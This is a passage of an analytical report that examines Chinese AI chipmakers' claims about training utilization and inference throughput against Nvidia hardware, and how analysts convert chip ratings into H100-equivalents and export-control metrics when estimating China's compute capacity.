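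The chip's performance at scale is less clear. The team reports training on "hundreds" of C550s, and its configuration for the larger model, with 76 billion parameters, appears to need 512. But the 23.4% comes from a 32-chip set-up, and the paper reports no MFU for the larger model. Two of the authors also work for MetaX, so this was a vendor test with a partner. The paper does describe what went wrong, including deadlocks and memory errors when the team split long texts across several servers.

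The same team has not provided a second measurement. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *SpikingBrain2.0* that training the successor model took under 7,000 hours on A100s. They don't explain why they used Nvidia's chips this time.

### Moore Threads' claims for the S5000

Moore Threads makes these claims about training on the S5000's product page:

- over 60% MFU on Llama3-70B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token)
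- over 40% MFU on DeepSeek-236B, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters
- 51% MFU on the video model Wan2.1
- up to 95% scaling efficiency at 10,000 cards
- a loss within 0.6% of that on a cluster of "international flagship products" during the first 30,000 steps of training DeepSeek-236B

The page doesn't give the number of cards behind the MFU figures for the two language models, but 环球网, a Chinese news site, does. It reported that at its December 2025 developer conference, Moore Threads attributed an MFU of 60% for dense models and 40% for mixture-of-experts models to its 10,000-card cluster. The video result comes from 16 cards. Moore Threads says they processed 61.83 samples per second but doesn't say how long or how detailed the samples were, so readers can't recalculate the 51%.

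Scaling efficiency compares the speed per card in a large cluster with the speed per card in a smaller one. It depends heavily on the size of the smaller cluster, which Moore Threads doesn't state precisely. A 5% loss would be good when going from 1,000 to 10,000 cards and extraordinary when going from 8 to 10,000. *MiCS* (2022), a paper on training in Amazon's cloud, gives both sizes. Its software kept 99.4% of the speed per chip when the cluster grew from 128 to 512 A100s, compared with 72% for a rival program.

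Moore Threads was more specific about scaling in May 2024, when it announced that it had trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 S4000s with Infinigence-AI, the company behind some of the HETHUB research. The run took 13.2 days, and the companies reported over 90% scaling efficiency compared with a single server. They also compared the model's scores on exam-style tests with those of models trained on "mainstream international" hardware, especially Nvidia's, without naming the chips. Such scores depend far more on the training data than on the hardware, so they are not evidence of the S4000's speed.

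### The 10,000-card run

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Moore Threads described a much bigger training run. *摩尔线程公布万卡级集群训练成绩 称国产芯片可训出前沿模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that a 10,000-card cluster completed the pre-training of a 236-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, from scratch through the final long-text stage, on more than 25 trillion tokens. The cluster reportedly spent over 90% of the time on effective training. 第一财经's *摩尔线程WAIC 2026披露三大“AI工厂”进展* (2026) repeats the 90% figure and the 95% scaling efficiency.

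If the account is accurate, this is by far the largest known training run on a startup's chips. DeepSeek's public 236-billion-parameter model uses about 21 billion parameters for each token. A model that uses the same number would take about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 25 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter SpikingBrain run.

But neither report names the model's developer, and no technical paper on the run is known. Moore Threads also hasn't said how long the run took, which would make the MFU easy to check. With a peak of 500 TFLOPS per card and 90% effective time, 10,000 cards would need about 20 days at 40% MFU, or about 40 days at 20%.

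The loss figures also differ. 钛媒体 gives the average difference over the first 30,000 steps as within 6 in 10,000 (0.06%), a tenth of the 0.6% on the product page, though even 0.6% would be small. Someone may have confused a percentage with a fraction, or the two figures may be calculated differently.

On 28 October 2026 Moore Threads released Megatron-MUSA-Titan, its software for training large mixture-of-experts models, as open source. DoNews' *摩尔线程开源万卡级MoE训练框架Megatron-MUSA-Titan*, a machine-written news brief, reports that the company has used it for long, stable runs on 10,000 cards with "high MFU", but gives no number. The release could be the most useful step Moore Threads has taken, because a customer with S5000s could now measure the MFU without first building a training system.

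### Outside authors on Moore Threads' chips

The best outside evidence for Moore Threads concerns whether its cards produce correct results, not how fast they run. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) describes the robot model from BAAI's verification project. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 Moore Threads cards, which 钛媒体 identifies as S5000s, and on 512 Nvidia GPUs. The final losses differed by at most 0.62%. On five tests of two-dimensional spatial reasoning, both versions averaged 75.82. Results on individual tests varied, with the Moore Threads version doing better at estimating distances and worse at planning a path through a cluttered scene.

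The runs on the two clusters differed in their settings for weight decay (which keeps parameters from growing too large) and for the warm-up at the start of training, so part of the gap in loss may not be due to the chips. The comparison ran for about 12,000 steps, much longer than the 300 steps in the Shanghai laboratory's test.

The paper doesn't report MFU, tokens per second or training times, and it doesn't name the Nvidia chip, so the speed of the cards can't be compared. The Moore Threads cluster had twice as many cards as the Nvidia one, but this doesn't establish that each card was half as fast, since the researchers may have just used the machines they had.

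A Peking University team has also used the S5000 to train EvoPhys-World, a model that generates virtual worlds. ZeR0 (2026), in *国产GPU训出世界模型，登上国际榜单，首提三大AI工厂*, reports that the model topped a Stanford ranking of such models. Moore Threads supported the project. The result suggests that researchers outside the company can do serious work on the card, but again it does not show how fast they can do it.

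### Utilization on Nvidia's chips

An MFU of 60% is high by any standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training. Two well-known reports from 2024 cover clusters of similar size to Moore Threads': ByteDance's on its MegaScale system, which used A100s, and Meta's on Llama 3, which used H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal models, covers much smaller models on H100s. The table compares them with the startups' results, using 16-bit peaks throughout:

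| Chip | Model | Number of chips | 16-bit peak (TFLOPS) | MFU | Delivered TFLOPS per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 52 and 100 billion parameters | 128 | 312 | 57% and 55% | 179 and 171 | *MiCS* |
| Nvidia A100 | 175 billion | 12,288 | 312 | 55% | 172 | ByteDance |
| Nvidia H100 | 405 billion | 8,192 to 16,384 | 989 | 38% to 43% | 380 to 430 | Meta |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.7 and 4 billion | about 330 for the larger (calculated) | 989 | 20% and 19% | 200 and 185 | *Mecellem Models* |
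| Nvidia B300 | mixture of experts | not found | 2,250 | 21% | 473 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Nvidia A800 | 7 billion | 32 | 312 | 26% | 80 | *SpikingBrain* |
| MetaX C550 | 7 billion | 32 | 280 (calculated) | 23% | 65 | *SpikingBrain* |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 70 billion | about 10,000 | 500 (inferred) | over 60% | 300 | Moore Threads |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 236 billion, mixture of experts | about 10,000 | 500 (inferred) | over 40% | 200 | Moore Threads |

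MFU on Nvidia GPUs has tended to fall with each generation, while delivered speed has risen. The B300 has a lower MFU than Meta's H100s and the A100s that trained large models, but it delivers more TFLOPS than either. Arithmetic speed has increased more than memory and link speed, so a faster chip spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. The S5000's claimed MFU of 60% is almost three times the B300's 21%, but the B300 would do 58% more useful arithmetic per second.

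A high MFU for the S5000 therefore also isn't absurd. The card has roughly half the H100's arithmetic capacity to keep busy, and more link bandwidth per rated TFLOPS. A100s, which are rated even lower, can reach 55% MFU across more than 12,000 chips.

Utilization depends as much on the model being trained as on the chip. An H100 reached about 41% with Meta's 405-billion-parameter model and half that with the small Turkish models, because larger layers give each chip more arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. Mixture-of-experts models usually have lower utilization because the chips must send tokens to and from the experts the router picks. MetaX's 23% on a 7-billion-parameter model and Moore Threads' 60% on a model ten times as big therefore don't show that Moore Threads' hardware or software is better.

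### Whether the S5000's figures fit together

The S5000 is rated at 1,000 TFLOPS, with no number format stated. Moore Threads' white paper implies 500 TFLOPS, which suggests that the 1,000 TFLOPS rating is for FP8. The white paper also presents FP8 arithmetic as the card's strength.

The training claims support the same conclusion. Moore Threads advertises that FP8 improves training speed by over 30%. If the 60% MFU came from an FP8 run and was calculated against a peak of 1,000 TFLOPS, the card would have delivered 600 TFLOPS in FP8, and so about 460 in BF16. With a BF16 peak of 500 TFLOPS, that would be 92% utilization. No large model trains that efficiently, and Moore Threads' own library reached only 86% on the S4000 in a bare matrix multiplication.

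The reported figures are much more plausible if the 60% refers to a BF16 peak of 500 TFLOPS, since a peak of 1,000 would require an implausibly fast H100. As calculated earlier, the S5000 would then deliver about 300 TFLOPS and the H100 about 405. Meta's H100s delivered 380 to 430, so Moore Threads seems to have compared its card with an H100 that was running properly. The mixture-of-experts claim gives 200 TFLOPS for the S5000, and at the same ratio the H100 would have delivered 270, or 27% of its peak. That is slightly better than the 21% calculated from Ant Group's costs for a similar chip on a similar model.

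It is very probable that the 1,000 TFLOPS claimed for the S5000 is its FP8 peak and that its BF16 peak is about 500 TFLOPS. The claims are consistent with each other and with outside measurements of the H100. They could still all be too high, because every figure for the S5000 comes from Moore Threads.

Moore Threads also doesn't explain how it calculates MFU, and some methods in use give higher results:

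| How Moore Threads might have got 60% | MFU in BF16 by the simple formula | Delivered BF16 TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, BF16 run | 60% | 300 |
| Attention included, texts of 8,192 tokens | 52% | 260 |
| Divided by the best achievable speed instead of the rating | 52% | 260 |
| FP8 run divided by the BF16 peak | 46% | 230 |
| Full recomputation counted as useful work | 45% | 225 |

Counting attention operations when calculating utilization is legitimate. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) does so, following Google's original definition. Including them adds about 15% to the operation count for Llama3-70B. *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves them out, but they would have added only about 2% to that model's count.

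There is also a precedent for calculating utilization from an achievable speed instead of the nominal peak. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a run on 4,096 AMD GPUs that delivered 52 to 64 TFLOPS each, or 27% to 33% of the nominal 192. The paper also reports 87% utilization relative to a lower, "achievable" speed. The row in the table assumes that the S5000's best achievable speed is 86% of its peak, as on the S4000.

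There is no evidence that Moore Threads used any of the more generous methods. Even if it did, the S5000 would deliver at least 225 TFLOPS, which is more than an A100 delivers in a good run and a little over half of what each of Meta's H100s delivers. Training speed in tokens per second would show whether Moore Threads used one of these methods. Each S5000 should process about 710 tokens per second when training Llama3-70B at 300 TFLOPS, and about 540 at 225 TFLOPS.

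### What MFU leaves out

Teams usually measure MFU while a run is going well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also gives a lower average of 18%, which includes the slow steps after restarts but excludes time when the cluster was not training.

For Moore Threads, an effective training time of 90% would lower an MFU of 60% to 54% over the whole run. The 90% is believable, since Meta reported a similar share for Llama 3 despite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Larger clusters don't always lose a larger share of their time. *MoFa* (2025) reports simulations in which the share of effective training time rose with cluster size, partly because saving the model took less time, though the gains shrank as failures became more frequent.

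Meta's failure rate also helps in judging claims of uninterrupted training. It works out to one interruption for every 2,100 days of a single GPU's work. At that rate:

| Run | Chips | Days | Interruptions to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain, if on 32 chips | 32 | 14 | 0.2 |
| SpikingBrain, if on 512 chips | 512 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Moore Threads' S4000 run of 2024 | about 1,000 | 13.2 | 6.3 |

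The SpikingBrain team reports more than two weeks without an interruption on the C550, but doesn't specify which of its set-ups this refers to. That would be ordinary on 32 chips but impressive on 512. Moore Threads also described its S4000 run as uninterrupted. This would be unlikely at Meta's failure rate, so perhaps the software replaced failed cards automatically and the company didn't count those replacements as interruptions.

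Utilization also depends on how the cluster is shared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that placing a job on randomly chosen servers in a 512-GPU cluster can slow it down by a factor of two or three, because its traffic must compete for the network. A vendor can run its demonstration on a block of neighbouring servers, which a customer renting part of a busy cluster may not get.

MFU also doesn't measure the engineering time needed to reach it. For SpikingBrain, MetaX employees helped with the work, which included converting Nvidia code to MetaX's platform, reorganizing the linear attention kernels, searching for suitable block sizes and replacing standard operations with MetaX's own libraries. Moore Threads advertises a conversion tool that it says cuts weeks of such work to hours, but neither company has published how many people worked on its large runs or for how long. If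 it takes ten engineers three months to raise MFU from 15% to 40%, a customer with a small cluster may decide the work isn't worthwhile and stay at 15%.

A short run can reach a good MFU without showing that a chip can train a model to completion. The Wan2.1 run on 16 cards is an example. Moore Threads describes the 236-billion-parameter run as a full training run, but the published comparison of losses stops after 30,000 steps. If each step covered 40 million tokens, training on 25 trillion tokens would take 625,000 steps, and the comparison would cover about the first 5%.

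## Inference tests with customers and partners

Two of the startups have published inference results that name an outside company. In December 2025 Moore Threads announced serving speeds for the S5000 that it reached with SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that sells access to AI models. In October 2026 Iluvatar CoreX compared its new Tiangai 300 with Nvidia's H200 and cited a test by Shanghai INESA, a state-owned technology group. Moore Threads gave absolute speeds and most of the test conditions, so outsiders can compare its results with others, while Iluvatar gave ratios and few conditions.

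### The S5000 with SiliconFlow

The model in the S5000 test was the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, according to 环球网. The product page from Moore Threads gives separate conditions for the two stages:

| | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per card | at least 4,000 tokens per second | at least 1,000 tokens per second |
| Length of text | prompts of 4,000 tokens | prompts of 1,000 tokens, replies of 2,000 |
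| Latency limit (average) | first token within 4 seconds | 100 milliseconds per token |

The test ran in FP8 on 48 cards in six servers. Two servers handled prefill and four handled decode, which stops long prompts from delaying other users' replies. The system also used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts extra tokens and checks them together, so one step can produce more than one token.

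Both speeds are physically plausible. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, which requires about 74 billion operations. At 4,000 tokens per second, a prefill card delivers about 296 TFLOPS, or 30% of the S5000's probable FP8 peak. In decode, each card must read perhaps 20 to 40 GB of weights per step, depending on how much of the model the cards duplicate. That takes 13 to 25 milliseconds, well within the limit.

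The decode limit is loose, though, because at 10 tokens per second a user waits more than three minutes for a 2,000-token reply. At that speed, a card can serve about 100 users at once, and batches this large make a high total throughput possible.

The two speeds also come from different workloads, so a buyer can't expect both at once. In the decode test, 32 cards produced 32,000 tokens per second, which is 1,000 per decode card but 667 per card when averaged over all 48. That output was enough for 16 replies per second, and the prompts for those replies needed only a quarter of the prefill cards' capacity. If the speeds per card stayed the same, using about 5 cards for prefill and 43 for decode would raise the total to 21 replies per second.

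Moore Threads states both latency limits as averages. In its white paper on the S5000, the company warns that average latency can look good even when a few long prompts make some users wait for seconds.

### DeepSeek's H800 service as a reference

DeepSeek has published figures for its own service on Nvidia's H800, which has the same rated peak as the H100 but slower links. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces the totals for 24 hours in February 2025, when an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each processed 608 billion prompt tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the speed per server as 73,700 prompt tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second.

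The figures are consistent with each other. At those speeds, the day's traffic would need about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, and the total of 226 is almost exactly the average number DeepSeek used. The speeds per server are therefore averages that include the service's quieter hours.

However, 56.3% of the prompt tokens were cached, meaning the service had processed the same text before and could load the stored results. Excluding cached tokens, each H800 in prefill handled about 4,030 tokens per second rather than 9,210.

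LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 16,500 prompt tokens and 5,700 output tokens per second for a server with eight H20s running DeepSeek-R1.

| | S5000 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt tokens per prefill card per second | at least 4,000 | 4,030 | 2,060 |
| Share of FP8 peak in prefill | 30% | 15% | 52% |
| Output tokens per decode card per second | at least 1,000 | 1,850 | 710 |
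| Output tokens per user per second | at least 10 | 20 to 22 | not found |

The S5000 appears to match the H800 in prefill and to reach 54% of its speed in decode. But the two sets of figures differ in several ways:

- **Load:** Moore Threads tested under heavy load, while DeepSeek averaged a day of real traffic.
- **Latency:** Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives DeepSeek's output speed as 20 to 22 tokens per second, twice the S5000's minimum.
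- **Length of text:** DeepSeek's chips had an average of about 5,000 earlier tokens to consult for each new one. In the S5000's decode test the average was about 2,000.
- **Software:** The S5000 result is ten months newer.
- **Cluster size:** DeepSeek used about 1,800 chips. A large cluster can spread the experts more thinly, so that each chip reads fewer weights per step.
- **Cached prompts:** Moore Threads doesn't mention any in this test.

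DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same architecture, so the difference in model should matter little. Of the known differences between the tests, only cluster size favours the H800, so under equal conditions an S5000 would probably fall behind an H800 in prefill and reach less than 54% of its speed in decode. The 54% decode ratio is still believable, since the S5000 has 48% of the H800's memory bandwidth. The S5000's prefill speed is nearly twice the H20's, which fits Moore Threads' claim of a 2.5-fold lead with longer prompts if the H20 was the baseline.

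Caching matters even more in the white paper that Moore Threads published in August 2026. The paper reports 95,920 prefill tokens per second for an eight-card server running GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with prompts of 64,000 tokens. That is 11,990 per card, three times the SiliconFlow result. But 90% of each prompt was cached, so each card processed only about 1,200 new tokens per second. Those new tokens required extra work, though, because the model had to relate them to the whole of a long prompt. The test stopped after one output token, so it did not measure decode speed.

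### The Tiangai 300 against the H200

The H200 is a demanding baseline for Iluvatar. It has the H100's arithmetic speed with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, and it is the most advanced Nvidia GPU that US rules allow into China, according to TecStudio's *Iluvatar CoreX diz que GPU Tiangai 300 supera NVIDIA H200* (2026). The Tiangai 300 has 144 GB of memory.

凤凰网's *国产GPU迈出一大步！天数智芯天垓300实测反超NVIDIA H200* (2026) separates INESA's result from those of Iluvatar's own laboratory:

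| Measurement | Tiangai 300 relative to H200 | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end throughput per card, with prefill and decode on separate cards | 1.05 times | INESA, July 2026 |
| Attention, 64,000-token context | 1.05 times | Iluvatar |
| Mixture-of-experts throughput, GLM-5.3, 64,000-token context | 1.15 times | Iluvatar |
| Wait for the first token, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 10% to 30% shorter | Iluvatar |
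| Image and video generation | 1.02 to 1.05 times | Iluvatar |
| Recommendation models | 1.21 times | Iluvatar |

雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？* adds that the third-party test covered four models and three kinds of task. It describes the 1.05 figure as the result for a particular model and deployment, so it may not be an average over all four models.

Neither article gives the most important settings, which are the number of cards in each system, the latency limit and the H200's software version. Nor does either identify who chose them. Iluvatar itself released the figure. INESA is more independent than Iluvatar's laboratory, but it is a state-owned company in Iluvatar's home city and has some interest in the success of domestic chips. Without the settings, the result is closer to a vendor test with a partner than to a test by an unrelated buyer.

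The 1.05 is the better measure of overall speed because the 1.15 may refer only to the expert layers, since Iluvatar reports attention separately. If so, the whole model would gain less than 15%.

Iluvatar also ran both chips in front of Chinese journalists on 28 October. In one image-generation test, the Tiangai 300 completed every task at 0.101 images per second, while the H200 completed 87.5% of them at 0.086, which puts Iluvatar's chip 17% ahead. 87.5% is seven out of eight, so the H200 may have failed only one task in a very short test. If it had finished that task in the same total time, its rate would have been 0.098 and the Tiangai 300's lead only 3%. The failure needs an explanation, but it shows little about speed. ServerNews' *Iluvatar CoreX заявила, что ИИ-ускоритель Tiangai 300 обошёл NVIDIA H200* (2026) reports that the Tiangai 300 took 0.64 seconds longer over the task.

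For training, Iluvatar switched to the older H100 and reported that the Tiangai 300 trained Qwen3-32B 1.33 times as fast, with eight cards on each side. Memory may account for the entire lead. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, full training of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 GB, which leaves about 16 GB for activations on each H100 and 80 GB on each Tiangai 300. If the H100s had to recompute all their activations, they would do 1.33 times as much work. The match could be a coincidence. Even if it is, an H200 would have been a better comparison because it has nearly as much memory as the Tiangai 300.

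Iluvatar may be counting two dies on each card as two GPUs. 凤凰网 describes an Iluvatar cabinet with 144 GPUs and about 10.1 TB of memory, or 70 GB per GPU, which is half of what a Tiangai 300 card has. INESA's figure is per card, so multiplying it by 144 could overstate the cabinet's speed twofold.

### How test conditions change a ratio

A 5% lead is small compared with the effect of the settings. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 H200 vs MI325X* reports the H200's throughput on a large DeepSeek model at three speeds per user, in a test that replays real coding sessions:

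| Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per H200 |
|---|---|
| 87 | 5,534 |
| 120 | 4,175 |
| 153 | 2,497 |

A stricter limit forces the operator to use smaller batches, so each chip serves fewer people. Near the first row's values, raising the required speed from 87 to 94 tokens per second would reduce the H200's throughput by about 5%. A tester could therefore create or remove a lead as large as Iluvatar's by slightly changing the speed required of one chip.

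Results also depend on how the tester matches the two chips. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B200 in decode, using values read off DeepSeek's published charts. Both chips ran the same model in groups of 64.

| Users per card | Ascend 950DT (tokens per second) | B200 (tokens per second) | Ascend relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
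| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

Huawei's Ascend looks almost as fast as Nvidia's B200 with 8 users and about a third as fast with 256. With few users, each chip spends much of its time on fixed delays, and the B200's extra capacity goes unused. An operator would use that capacity to serve more users. If each user must get 200 tokens per second, the Ascend can serve about 35 users and the B200 about 115. Interpolating between the measured points gives total throughput of about 7,000 and 22,900 tokens per second, so the Ascend reaches 31% of the B200's throughput. At 300 tokens per second per user, it reaches 30%.

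So the same measurements can give 93% or about 30%, depending on whether the tester fixes the number of users or the speed each user gets. Fixing the speed is usually fairer, because it lets each chip run the largest batch that still satisfies customers. Iluvatar says its 1.15 result held user experience equal, which suggests it fixed the speed. The published accounts of INESA's test don't make clear whether that test did the same.

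How a system divides its cards between prefill and decode matters for a similar reason. A system whose chips have strong arithmetic and modest bandwidth needs fewer prefill cards and more decode cards than one whose chips have the opposite strengths. If both systems have to use the same split, some of one system's cards may sit idle, as the S5000's prefill cards did in its decode test.

Software can have a larger effect than any of these settings. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in serving DeepSeek V4 within 26 days. The gain was that large because the first version was poor, and an established model would improve much less. But GLM-5.3 is a recent model, so an H200 running an early version of the software for it would be easy to outperform. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* notes that the best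 configuration for the H200 may have changed by the time a reader returns to the page.

Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists the model, number format, software, division of cards and full launch command for each of its hardware tests. If Iluvatar published the H200's tokens per second with those details, anyone with access to an H200 could check whether the one in Iluvatar's test had run properly, without needing a Tiangai 300.

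### Announcements that a chip supports a model

Chinese chipmakers announce support for new models far more often than they publish speeds. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reports that Moore Threads adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to the S5000 for training and inference, including support for compressed versions. The announcement lists number formats and software tools and mentions "improved inference performance", but gives no speed or baseline.

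The announcement for Jiutian, a 35-billion-parameter model from the state-owned operator China Mobile, is similar. *Moore Threads S5000 completes the adaptation of China Mobile's Day 35B* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that in tests the S5000 could "stably support high concurrency inference requests", but this phrase doesn't specify how many simultaneous requests the card handled.

Like the Kimi K3 announcement, these two are evidence that a model runs, but not of how fast. To estimate capacity, an analyst needs tokens per card per second, the length of the prompts and replies, and the latency limit. The two announcements still help a buyer who wants to run Jiutian rule out chips that don't support it. China Mobile is a large potential customer, so the work on Jiutian may lead to orders.

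### Sales, prices and idle capacity

Customers who spend their own money have a reason to care whether a chip works, so their purchases could be better evidence than a demonstration. The startups' sales are growing fast:

| Company | Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | first half of 2026 | 1,736 | 147% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | first half of 2026 | 946 | 192% |
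| MetaX | first quarter of 2026 | 562 | 75% |
| Enflame | first quarter of 2026 | not found | 1,475% |
| Biren | 2025 | not found | 207% |

The Iluvatar figures come from Peddie's *Iluvatar CoreX turns demand into profit* (2026), and the others come from Global Times. ServerNews reports that Iluvatar is deploying the Tiangai 300 in the tens of thousands. Sales on that scale suggest that the chips work at least to some degree.

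Buyers often can't choose freely. US rules keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China, and Beijing discourages companies from buying foreign ones. Some tenders exclude imported equipment altogether. TechNode's *China Mobile signs 155 million yuan deal for its compute platform* (2026) describes one such project in Guangdong, which will use Huawei's Ascend 910C. The result of such a tender doesn't show how the winning chip compares with Nvidia's.

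That report also shows why contract figures need checking. It gives the platform's speed as 160 exaFLOPS at FP16. An Ascend 910C delivers about 800 TFLOPS, so the platform would need about 200,000 chips, and the contract price would work out to less than 800 yuan per chip. The real speed is probably a thousand times lower.

A shortage weakens the evidence further, because even a slow chip can sell out. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president at Moore Threads, told the newspaper 中国证券报 in July 2026 that demand for computing power exceeded supply. When buyers have options, some still choose Nvidia. TecStudio reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent prefer Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 to Huawei's Ascend 950PR for inference. This concerns Huawei rather than the startups, but it suggests that large customers don't treat Chinese and American chips as equals.

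Sales are better evidence of how Chinese chips compare with one another than of how they compare with foreign chips, because political pressure doesn't favour Moore Threads over Iluvatar or Huawei. Repeat orders from a customer that has tried several domestic chips would be especially useful evidence, but the companies' published growth rates don't separate repeat orders from first purchases.

A few public contracts list prices, which could show what customers think a chip is worth. Shanghai University paid 37,800 yuan for one MetaX N260 card in 2026, while a branch of the Shanghai police paid 30,000 yuan each for three Nvidia GPUs with at least 24 GB of memory. The police contract suggests that some public bodies can still buy Nvidia's products, but it doesn't name the model, so the two prices can't be compared per unit of speed.

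Rental prices would be better evidence of performance, because a customer can stop renting a disappointing chip, but no market rental price is known for any of the startups' accelerators. Moore Threads' white paper gives only an estimate of what an operator might earn from a fully loaded server. The estimate works out to 112 yuan per card per hour, four times what Ant Group reported paying for a device that matches the H100 or H800. About 69% of the estimated income comes from cached tokens, which need little computation. Moore Threads also warns that real throughput will be lower, and its estimate leaves out electricity, depreciation and maintenance. No customer is known to have earned that much.

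Evidence of failure is just as scarce. There are no publicly known tender acceptance tests that report speeds, detailed customer complaints or idle rates for clusters of the startups' chips. *上海智算产业向高质量要生产力* (中国证券报, 2026) reports a consensus in Shanghai's computing industry that growth through capital and scale alone is approaching its limit. The city had more than 120 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity, of which its scheduling platform managed nearly 20. Owners can use their chips without the platform, so the rest wasn't necessarily idle.

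Even if the idle rate were known, it would not by itself show how well the chips perform. A cluster can sit idle because its chips are slow or hard to program, but also because it is far from its customers, costs too much or was built before there was any demand. To attribute the idleness to the chips, an analyst would need to compare their idle rate with that of Nvidia chips in the same region and at a similar price.

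## How to discount ratings when estimating Chinese AI capacity

Estimates of China's AI computing power have to add up chips of very different speeds. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview about Huawei and Nvidia, treats the total as chip quality multiplied by quantity. Most published estimates measure quality by rated peak performance, without correcting it.

### H100-equivalents

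The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work as a mixed stock of chips. The research institute Epoch AI calculates it by dividing each chip's dense FP8 peak by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch divides its 16-bit peak by the H100's 989 TFLOPS. By this method, Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 equals 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million.

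Epoch AI calls this an on-paper comparison that ignores memory, software and the links between chips. It expects Huawei's real performance to be lower but doesn't estimate by how much.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method for every chip that Chinese organisations can reach, including smuggled chips and rented ones abroad. The total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This total does not account for memory, software or burnt-out chips. A companion estimate, calculated from the computing that Chinese models need, is nearly the same. The agreement is weak evidence about utilization, because estimating capacity from a workload requires an assumption about how busy the chips are.

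Conversions between Chinese and Nvidia chips can rest on unstated assumptions. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) equates about 3 million Huawei dies with about 1 million export-controlled chips, probably H100s. ChinaTalk rates the Ascend 910B, which has one computing die, at 0.34 of an H100, so 3 million of them would equal about 1 million H100s. RAND's figure is therefore consistent with using rated peak performance and assuming that nearly every die ends up in a working chip. If only 80% of the dies survived packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, the total would be equivalent to about 800,000 H100s.

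The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares chips by rated performance and memory bandwidth, but it also cites a measurement by DeepSeek's researchers, who found that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. The report uses this figure to argue that Nvidia's H200 is far better for training, but the figure is for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. ChinaTalk's conversion puts the 910C's rated performance at 77% of the H100's. The 910C therefore achieved a share of its rated performance about 78% as large as the H100's share, which is useful for estimating how much to discount the ratings of Huawei's chips.

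Ranking chips by rating alone can give odd results. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Biren's BR100 allegedly led the world in operations per second for a brief time, though it had only half the H100's memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes an Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, that may help because it also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

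### Total processing performance

US export rules use a unit called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip supports several number formats, the format with the highest TPP counts. The H20's 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits gives a TPP of 2,368, and the H200's 989 gives 15,824. *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), from the Japanese bank MUFG, lists the same values, rounded. The October 2022 limits of 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits both equal a TPP of 4,800.

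TPP has one advantage over TFLOPS. If a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length halves, its TPP is the same in every format, so an analyst can't inflate it by choosing the 8-bit figure. This advantage disappears with FP4, a 4-bit format, on chips whose speed more than doubles between 8 and 4 bits. Nvidia's B300, for example, has a TPP of 36,000 at 16 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits.

TPP also ignores memory. The table compares several chips with the H100 by TPP and by bandwidth:

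| Chip | TPP | TPP relative to H100 | Memory bandwidth relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads S4000 | 1,600 | 10% | 23% |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 15% | 119% |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 8,000 (inferred) | 51% | 48% |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 51% | 48% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 51% | 119% |
| Biren BR104 | 8,192 | 52% | 24% |

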